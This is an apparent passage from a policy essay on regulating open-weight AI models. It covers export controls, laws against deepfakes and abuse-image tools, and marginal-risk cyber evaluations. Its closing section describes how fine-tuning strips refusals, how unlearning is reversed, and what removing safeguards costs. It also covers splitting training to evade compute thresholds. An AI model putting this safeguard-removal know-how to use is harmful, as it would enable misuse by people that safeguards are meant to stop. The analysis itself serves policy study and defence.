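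Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and suggest that the controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing its companies to build cheaper models. The gap between American and Chinese models did narrow during three years of restrictions, but we don't know how much it would have narrowed without them. A shortage of chips may still be keeping Chinese companies a few months behind. When the US government approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its own developers from buying it, to create demand for Chinese chips. As those chips improve, American export licences will matter less.

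The November threshold gives a sense of how fast efficiency could wear a rule down. Suppose a company uses computing just under the limit and gets 40% of its theoretical speed, or about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. To reach 10^26 operations, the level in the abandoned rule on closed weights, it would need

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or between ten and eleven years. At present that is a strong barrier. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, however, then after three years the same ability would take a twenty-seventh as much, and the company could train the model in about five months without a licence. The regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would bring in more ordinary businesses.

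A company could also divide the work among ten data centres, each just under the limit, which could together perform 10^26 operations in about a year. The November rule addresses this by adding up "linked" data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole. But distributed training methods are designed to minimise communication between sites, which work alone for long stretches and exchange results only occasionally. Lawyers could argue about whether such sites form a unified whole, and Morrison Foerster singles out the rules for adding them up as an issue for companies to raise during the comment period.

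Training a model across scattered machines works, but public demonstrations have been fairly small. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion weights on machines on three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Later projects have probably gone well beyond that. Training a frontier model this way would still take thousands of advanced chips, which somebody would have to sell or rent out. A loose group of volunteers would struggle to do this unnoticed, but a state or a large company with several foreign subsidiaries might manage it.

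Someone who only wants to misuse an existing open-weight model doesn't need to train it, because the developer has already paid for that. Each improvement in compression or efficiency also lets the model run on cheaper machines. Hardware controls are therefore most effective against the few organisations that want to build a new frontier model. They become less effective over time against the many people who want to run an older one.

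## The case for punishing harmful use

Someone who runs an older model on a laptop may be beyond the reach of export law, but criminal law still applies to what they do with it. If one person uses a model to make sexual images of a colleague and another uses the same model to write a novel, supporters of this position want to punish the first person and anyone who supplies tools made for abuse, but not to restrict general-purpose models.

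### Why target the act

A ban on a model affects everyone who uses it, whereas a law against fraud affects only people who commit fraud. In the 10a Labs study, three-quarters of the applications built on safety-stripped models had no clearly malicious purpose, and a ban on those models would affect these applications too.

Such a law also works regardless of where the model came from. If prosecutors can prove that a man published a fake nude image of his neighbour, they don't need to know whether he made it with a Chinese open-weight model, an American closed one or a photo editor. Legislators don't have to update the law for each new model, and no foreign developer has to cooperate.

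Regulators who act before release have to forecast misuse, and a mistaken forecast can deprive millions of people of a useful model. Punishing harmful use doesn't require a forecast, because a court judges an act that has already happened, and the defendant can contest the evidence.

Supporters make an exception for tools built for abuse. A model retrained to make images of child sexual abuse has hardly any legitimate users, so society loses very little by banning it.

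### Four legal targets

Lawmakers can target harmful acts, purpose-built tools, platforms that carry the output, or firms whose products cause damage.

| Target | Law | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts | US TAKE IT DOWN Act: publishing real or fake intimate images without consent | In force since 19 May 2025 |
| Harmful acts | England and Wales: creating fake intimate images of adults | In force since 6 February 2026 |
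| Tools | UK: making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Passed on 29 April 2026; official text from August marks it as not yet in force |
| Tools | UK: making or supplying a nudification tool | Passed on 29 April 2026; police guidance published on 15 October |
| Tools | EU: ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
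| Platforms | US TAKE IT DOWN Act: removing reported images within 48 hours | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| Firms | EU revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Harmful acts

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban took effect as soon as the president signed it, according to the privacy association IAPP. The maximum sentence for publishing an image is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

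The first conviction under the Act came in April 2026. James Strahler harassed at least six women with messages that included real and AI-generated nude images, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio). He was sentenced to 15 years in September (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Because the Act's maximum sentence is low, most of those years must be for his other offences, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

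The English offence goes further because it covers creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. As written, it therefore applies to a person who runs a model at home and shows the results to nobody. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* gives the offence's starting date as 6 February 2026.

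American prosecutors have less power over private use. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge against a Wisconsin man who had modified Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and made thousands of realistic images of child abuse. The court held that the constitution protects possessing such images at home if they depict no particular child, as PACT's *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026) explains. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge accepted that precedent required this result but wanted further guidance from the Supreme Court. The man still faces charges of producing and distributing the images.

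### Tools made for abuse

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum of five years in prison. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so a file of model weights almost certainly counts as one. People have a defence if they did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect it, or if they were working to detect crime.

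The offence depends on the tool's purpose. It covers a model that someone has retrained for abuse, because that model is "made or adapted" for it, but not a general image model that some people misuse. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes models optimised to generate abuse images as one of the offence's targets. A model retrained for pornography in general is a harder case, since its maker may never have mentioned children, even if many users want it for generating abuse images of them.

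The ban on possession could help with models that people run at home. Police still need another reason to seize a computer, but if they find a banned model on it, they can bring a charge without proving which images the model made.

The Act's other tool offence covers nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The legal news site Mondaq lists making, adapting and supplying such a tool as offences, but not possessing one. Downloading one in England is therefore not an offence under this provision, though the person may commit the creation offence by using it.

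Neither tool offence took effect immediately. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the nudification offence but does not include a starting date.

The EU's ban, which took effect on 2 December, is broader in one respect. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put an AI system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against making such material. That could affect a general image generator with weak safeguards, even if nobody designed it for abuse. Supporters of punishing only harmful use might think this goes too far, although a company that sells an image generator can add a filter fairly easily.

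Broad tool bans also face constitutional challenges in the United States. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI, which makes the AI assistant Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. The technology news site Techdirt has no sympathy for nudification apps but argues that the law is overbroad and probably unconstitutional.

### Platforms that carry the output

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act's rules for platforms. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid requests to remove images. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

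The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, objecting that the companies gave victims no way to request removal of images from their platforms. A company could apparently fix that by adding a complaints process and keep selling the tool. FTC staff had made no formal finding that any of the companies broke the law.

The authorities can also take whole sites offline. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized websites that published fake nude images of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported. In November the UK regulator Ofcom proposed tougher rules on child abuse material, including AI-generated material, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

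These measures limit how far an image spreads, which matters a great deal to the victim, but they do nothing about images that offenders keep or share privately.

### Firms liable for damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A business that substantially modifies a product and sells it takes on the manufacturer's liability, so a company that strips the safeguards from a model and builds a paid service on it could have to compensate people the service injures.

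The directive has two large gaps. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects most hobbyists who give altered models away. It also covers only certain kinds of damage, such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a pensioner losing savings to an AI-written scam.

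It is also unclear whether a model is defective when it does what a malicious user asks. Courts will consider the product's foreseeable uses, which should favour victims where misuse is common and a simple filter would have prevented it.

American courts may have to decide how far a developer's responsibility extends. People are suing xAI over sexual images that Grok made of them, and xAI has sued a user. Techdirt links to a report that one lawsuit has expanded to include Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion. If developers have to pay for what strangers do with published weights, some will stop publishing them, and liability will have much the same effect as controls before release.

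### Prosecutions and the scale of abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, reported in January 2026 that it had found 3,440 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

Kamachee and colleagues cite a second measure, the number of reports to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that involve generative AI, which rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These reports include other kinds of exploitation, such as guides to grooming children. Neither figure is a count of offenders, because one person can make hundreds of videos and several people can report the same one.

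People who are caught can face severe penalties. Strahler received 15 years, and another Ohio man received 14 years for distributing child abuse images and using AI to make more from pictures of real children. In early 2025 police made dozens of arrests connected to an international group with hundreds of members that shared AI-made abuse images. We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, but the first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act took almost 11 months.

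### Why longer sentences do little

A simple way to estimate deterrence is to multiply the chance of punishment by its size. For illustration, suppose 10,000 people a year make sexual deepfakes at home, and courts convict 20 of them and send each to prison for two years. The expected penalty per offender is

20/10,000 × 730 days ≈ 1.5 days.

If legislators double the sentence to four years, the expected penalty rises to about three days. If the sentence stays at two years but the police catch 500 people instead of 20, the expected penalty rises to about 36 days. To reach 36 days with longer sentences alone, judges would have to send each of the 20 to prison for 50 years.

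In this formula, doubling the chance of conviction has the same effect as doubling the sentence. But a 0.2% chance can grow many times over, while longer sentences soon become grossly disproportionate. Criminologists also generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

The formula describes people who weigh consequences, and not all offenders do. Police charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025 and again in April, and he kept harassing women after each release. Prison keeps such a person away from new victims, even if it deters nobody else.

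### Why detection is rare

When someone misuses a hosted AI model, its operator may notice and tell the police. Techdirt reports that several people were arrested for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases because the social network X had reported them. A model on a home computer has no operator who could make such a report.

The police therefore tend to find people who have contacted someone else. Strahler sent threats to his victims, who complained to local police. Police learned of the other Ohio man through reports about his activity on a messaging app, according to the prosecutors' statement *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*. Someone who makes similar images and tells nobody is unlikely to appear in a court record.

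A person can make a sexual deepfake from an ordinary social media photo without contacting the woman in it. She may find out only when someone publishes the image, sends it to her colleagues or uses it to blackmail her. Until then she has nothing to report, so the police can seldom enforce a law against creating such images unless they find them while investigating something else.

Even after someone files a complaint, a conviction is far from certain. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn these cases are getting harder to prosecute.

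### Licences and use policies

Developers can forbid harmful uses in a model's licence or acceptable-use policy. Normally only the developer can enforce these private rules, by suing for breach of contract or copyright, and a victim is not a party to the agreement.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It looked mainly at model cards, the pages where developers describe their models. Only 106 of the models (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which impose almost no conditions on use.

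Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Counting the 96 Qwen models would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40%. Many people who strip safeguards from Qwen models may never have seen the policy.

A policy that users have seen may still not bind them. American courts are sceptical of terms that a website links to without asking users to agree. A permissive licence also gives people broad rights that a separate policy can't easily take back. A copyright suit may fail too, because copyright requires a human author and a computer sets a model's weights during training. Above all, the developer of an open-weight model usually can't tell who broke the rules.

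Chae and colleagues want developers to adopt standard use policies, write them into licences designed for AI models, and disclose which earlier models each new one builds on. These measures would probably help with companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect. But the threat of a breach of contract claim would not deter someone willing to risk prison for making child abuse images.

### Harm that comes before punishment

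Punishment is a poor answer to single-event harm. If someone releases a pathogen that kills a million people, a life sentence doesn't undo it, and the attacker may not expect to survive to serve it. Compensation also fails, because a company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for at most 1% of it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company far too little reason to be careful.

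Supporters can reply that police can intervene before an attack. Many countries already punish attempts, conspiracies and the possession of biological weapons, and police can arrest someone still gathering materials. That works only if they learn of the plan in time. A conspirator might talk or a supplier might report a suspicious order, but a person who works alone with a local model gives police fewer chances to find out.

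Deterrence also works least well on the few determined people who are most likely to cause such a disaster. Someone can reasonably favour punishment as the main response to fraud and deepfakes and still want controls, before release, on the few models that could help cause a catastrophe.

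## The case for leaving weights open and strengthening defences

Supporters of leaving weights open doubt that controls on even the most capable models can last long. They would instead invest in making attacks fail, for example by blocking fraudulent payments before they go through.

### Defences that work against every attacker

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. Restricting such models to a few organisations would therefore require the cooperation of every state and company able to build one. They also think that relying on this cooperation would make society more fragile, because people who expect dangerous models to stay restricted have little reason to prepare for one becoming widely available.

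Controls also burden law-abiding users most. If a law requires a licence to run a powerful model, a hospital will apply and wait, while a fraudster will look for an unlicensed copy.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. But an email provider can see that a new account has sent the same message to 50,000 strangers, and a bank can see that a pensioner is about to empty an account.

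Suppose a country suffers 1,000 successful scams a week and open-weight models help with 300 of them. A perfect ban on the models would stop at most 300 scams, and fewer if some fraudsters switched to another tool. A bank check that catches 40% of fraudulent payments would stop 400, including scams by people who write their own emails. The ban could stop more scams than the check if open-weight models helped with most of them, or if the check caught less than 30%.

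*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026 by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, supports part of this case by arguing that restrictions push users towards unaudited services. It cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The survey is fairly weak evidence about criminals, since an office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot is mostly trying to save time. The paper also calls for safeguards in the chips that run the models, rather than openness alone.

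Some supporters want governments to pay for safer open models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that an American withdrawal would leave the world using Chinese models, regardless of their safeguards. Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers, payable only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety.

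### Washington's advice to monitor

The US government took a cautious version of this position in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* after considering 332 public comments. The report concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

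NTIA therefore advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Officials would collect evidence, through research and perhaps compulsory audits, and agree on warning signs. They would also measure how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to some models.

The Trump administration has continued to allow open weights and has kept some of the monitoring. Its voluntary review of new models excludes open-weight ones, although Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, describes the exemption as covering only open models made by American companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has continued to test Chinese open-weight models.

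Washington also promotes American open models. The Energy Department supports them through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. In September Congress advanced a bill to encourage their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The administration has also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials would then know which businesses depend on these models, but not who misuses them.

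The federal government has made the least progress on NTIA's advice to prepare to act. It still has no licensing rule for published weights, so a bad test result would not by itself stop an American company from releasing a model.

### Marginal risk, and what Kimi K3 added

NTIA asked officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing technology. Put as a subtraction,

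marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The test is meant to prevent governments from treating an open model more strictly than equally dangerous systems. The second term is difficult to estimate because someone has to decide what attackers would have used otherwise.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much depends on that decision. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the model on an attack against a simulated company network with about 20 machines. To complete the attack, a model must carry out 32 steps in sequence without human help. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

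| Kimi K3 compared with | Average steps completed | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open model before it | 17 against 11 | Six more steps, and one complete attack in ten attempts |
| The most capable US closed models, safeguards off | 17 against 28.5 | No new ability |
| The same closed models, safeguards on | Not measured | Possibly a lot, since Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop the attack |

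The first row is the fair comparison for a criminal whom the closed models refuse, because that person would otherwise have used GLM-5.2. A developer who wants to publish will prefer the second row, which makes Kimi K3 look almost harmless, but few people can use the closed models in that row with their safeguards off. A well-funded intelligence agency may have skilled hackers of its own and gain little from either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The marginal risk of a single release therefore differs between groups of attackers, and an average over all of them can hide the risk from the group that matters.

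One success in ten also needs some interpretation. If that were the true rate and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

With only ten attempts, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to more than 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for noisy attempts, whereas in a real company the first failure might alert someone.

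For a later model, GLM-5.3, Anthropic measured something close to the missing third row. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique and task, and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The paper concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but accepts that the release also helps defenders. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in that contrast, but the comparison is the right one for attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards.

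### How far open models trail

Release lag is the time between an ability appearing in closed models and in open ones. AISI first published a measurement of this lag for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI tested the models in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts per model at each task. Eighteen of these tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years' experience. The second was the simulated network attack, which each model tried ten times.

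For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

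AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are a little misleading because DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who rents hardware may pay more.

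The study has several limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than the figures suggest. It regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Most importantly, the closed models that matched GLM-5.2 came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Open models might take longer to repeat those jumps.

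By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had given a partial answer in *The Epoch Brief*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while Mythos Preview scored 165. They put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

This gap looks wider than the one AISI found only because Epoch AI counted back from October, whereas AISI counted back from the open model's release. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, five to six months after GPT-5.4, a gap well within AISI's range.

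A closed model's safeguards may also slow its open imitators, which might explain why open models do worse at hacking than at other work. A US official has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that, if so, Moonshot would have collected few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those requests. This is only a hypothesis, and GLM-5.3's results a few weeks later suggest that a developer can close much of the gap by training directly for hacking.

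Frontier models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, with their safeguards off, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, one could do the same in the first half of 2027.

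### What defenders can finish in the time

AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools.

Defenders can find and fix many software flaws in a few months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month. The November figures come from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks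 in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

However, getting a fix to users can take far longer than finding the flaw. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital scanner or an old router may not get the fix for years, if ever.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose developers publish code changes before the updated browser reaches users. For each of six releases, the model turned those changes into a working attack for roughly $1,000. A user who visited a malicious web page could lose files from their computer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though better instructions or a stronger model might change that.

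A strategy based on patching has the drawback that each published fix gives attackers clues about the flaw, which leaves anyone slow to update worse off than before. Software makers can reduce the danger by delivering changes sooner after publishing them, which depends more on their release schedules than on AI policy.

Defenders may have less time to prepare for biological misuse. AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking, so a model able to help with a pathogen might not stay closed for four to seven months.

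Governments could probably extend DNA screening faster than any other defence. A company that makes DNA to order compares each request with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Many suppliers already do this, and it works whether the customer consulted an open model, a closed one or a textbook. But even if nine out of ten suppliers screen, that does little to stop a buyer who seeks out the one that doesn't. Making the last supplier screen may take a law in another country, and few legislatures can pass one in seven months.

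Treatments take longer. In 2020, regulators first approved a fully tested coronavirus vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, and researchers had already spent years on related viruses. Seven months, or about 213 days, would have been too short. Governments can use the time to stockpile masks, improve ventilation and keep vaccine factories ready, but they can't make a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has seen.

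### What control would cost

Restricting open weights would take away legitimate uses. AISI mentions privacy, the freedom to adapt a model, and the ability to build on it knowing that nobody will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the July intrusion into its systems after the filters on closed models blocked the work.

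In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

The developer of a closed model can cut off its users, and so can the developer's government. In June, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Poorer countries have few alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a study which found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing, and that only 30 of those countries have regions with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, nearly as many as the 52 in all the other countries combined. For a country without AI chips, a small open model on an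 ordinary server may be the only kind it can run for itself. A strict rule may affect such models least if it covers only frontier models.

Privacy suffers most under rules that apply after release. A government doesn't need to inspect anyone's computer to forbid a developer to publish weights, but to stop people from running weights that are already public, it would need to know what happens on private machines. NTIA points out that local use both protects confidential data and limits monitoring of misuse, because nothing leaves the user's computer.

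The proposal in *The Open-Weight Paradox* has the same difficulty. Chips would confirm that they were running approved work and limit the computing power available for anything else. The aim is to let weights circulate freely under supervision, though the paper acknowledges that civil liberties would need protection. This scheme might well catch more misuse than a ban on publishing weights. But novelists as well as fraudsters would have to accept monitoring by their chips, and the many chips already in use have no such mechanism.

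In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may also apply, but Vagle considers it unsettled whether weights are speech at all. The nearest precedents concern source code, the text programmers write to create software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. However, researchers publish weights as part of their scientific work, and a court might protect the act of publishing.

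If weights count as speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. American courts treat such restraints with particular suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, prove their case and allow prompt review by a judge. A licensing office for AI models could probably meet those conditions, but not if its officials left applications undecided.

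### Attackers with the same tools

Critics of this position reply that attackers get the same models as defenders and can often use them sooner. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders also have to get permission, test each change and keep the service running, while an attacker who breaks something by mistake loses little.

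Both sides can cite events from the months after GLM-5.3's release. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may understate the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

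On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of closed ones. The agency gave no figures, so the share of attacks involving open weights is unknown. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, their tools were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

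That last finding is good evidence that defences work where people have them, but it is less reassuring about organisations that had years to adopt good practice and did not. A small charity or a town council may lack the staff to install every update, and faster attacks leave it less time to do so. Money for defences would have to reach these organisations to make much difference, and supporters of openness are often vague about who would pay.

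Monitoring also has a timing problem, because NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a model with a dangerous ability. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes had shown that the model would attempt an attack when told to, but neither had the power to delay a Chinese company's release.

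Four days' warning can still help a security team decide what to patch first. The warning is more useful if officials have already agreed what each test result will trigger, such as emergency money for hospitals or a delay for developers within their jurisdiction. If a foreign developer won't wait, emergency defences may be the officials' only option.

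## Do safeguards survive once anyone can alter the model?

Emergency defences would matter less if a model stayed harmless no matter who held it. A rule binding a few developers would then also restrict everyone who later downloaded, compressed or retrained their models, and the regulator would not have to find those people. But if a hobbyist can remove the safeguards in an afternoon, the rule only delays misuse, and the regulator has to keep the weights private or act on hosts, hardware or users.

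Tamper resistance is the amount of data, computing and skill it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights. It depends heavily on when the developer adds the safeguard.

### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

During its main training, a model learns chemistry, programming and much else from trillions of words of text. Most developers then add a much shorter round of training to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. This hides the knowledge without deleting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, cites an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

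Safeguards can be removed easily. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI further trained a copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss. The altered copy refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model. In one version, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that forbidden topics scramble its internal processing and other topics leave it unchanged. Someone who then removes the model's refusals should get nothing useful from it, but in practice the knowledge is usually recoverable. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

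A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable texts as well as a computer.

### What a step of retraining costs

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability in training steps. Each step runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues found that people who invent defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defences failed after several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

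Part of that gap may come from the difference in units, since each step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples a step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps. But people also differ in how hard they try to break a defence. An inventor tends to test a defence against the attacks it was designed for, and a defence that stops one kind of retraining can fail against another. The methods that resist retraining for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

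Several hundred steps is very little work. In the longest test that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran for their study of data filtering, 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly six seconds a step. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the whole run costs

2 chips × 17 hours × $3 ≈ $100,

and 300 steps cost about $3 and take half an hour. Those figures are for a model with 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, about 15 times as many, so the same 10,000 steps might cost $1,500 or more and would need a much larger machine. That would put off some hobbyists. But only one person has to pay it if they publish the result.

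The number of steps is also a rather odd measure of difficulty, because someone with the skill, code and hardware to run 100 steps can almost certainly run 5,000 by leaving the computer on overnight. Finding good retraining data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computer.

Results from 2026 are no more encouraging for defences added after the main training. *TamperBench* (2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering and found such defences "largely unsuccessful under systematic stress testing". It also compared base models with versions given further training. Which version was more resistant depended on the model family, with opposite results for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so a regulator can't assume that further training makes a model safer to release. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) addresses why defences against malicious retraining erode as training continues.

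Retraining can remove a safeguard even when nobody intends it to. In the data-filtering study, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could presumably weaken a safeguard in the same way without noticing.

### Filtering out biological-threat material

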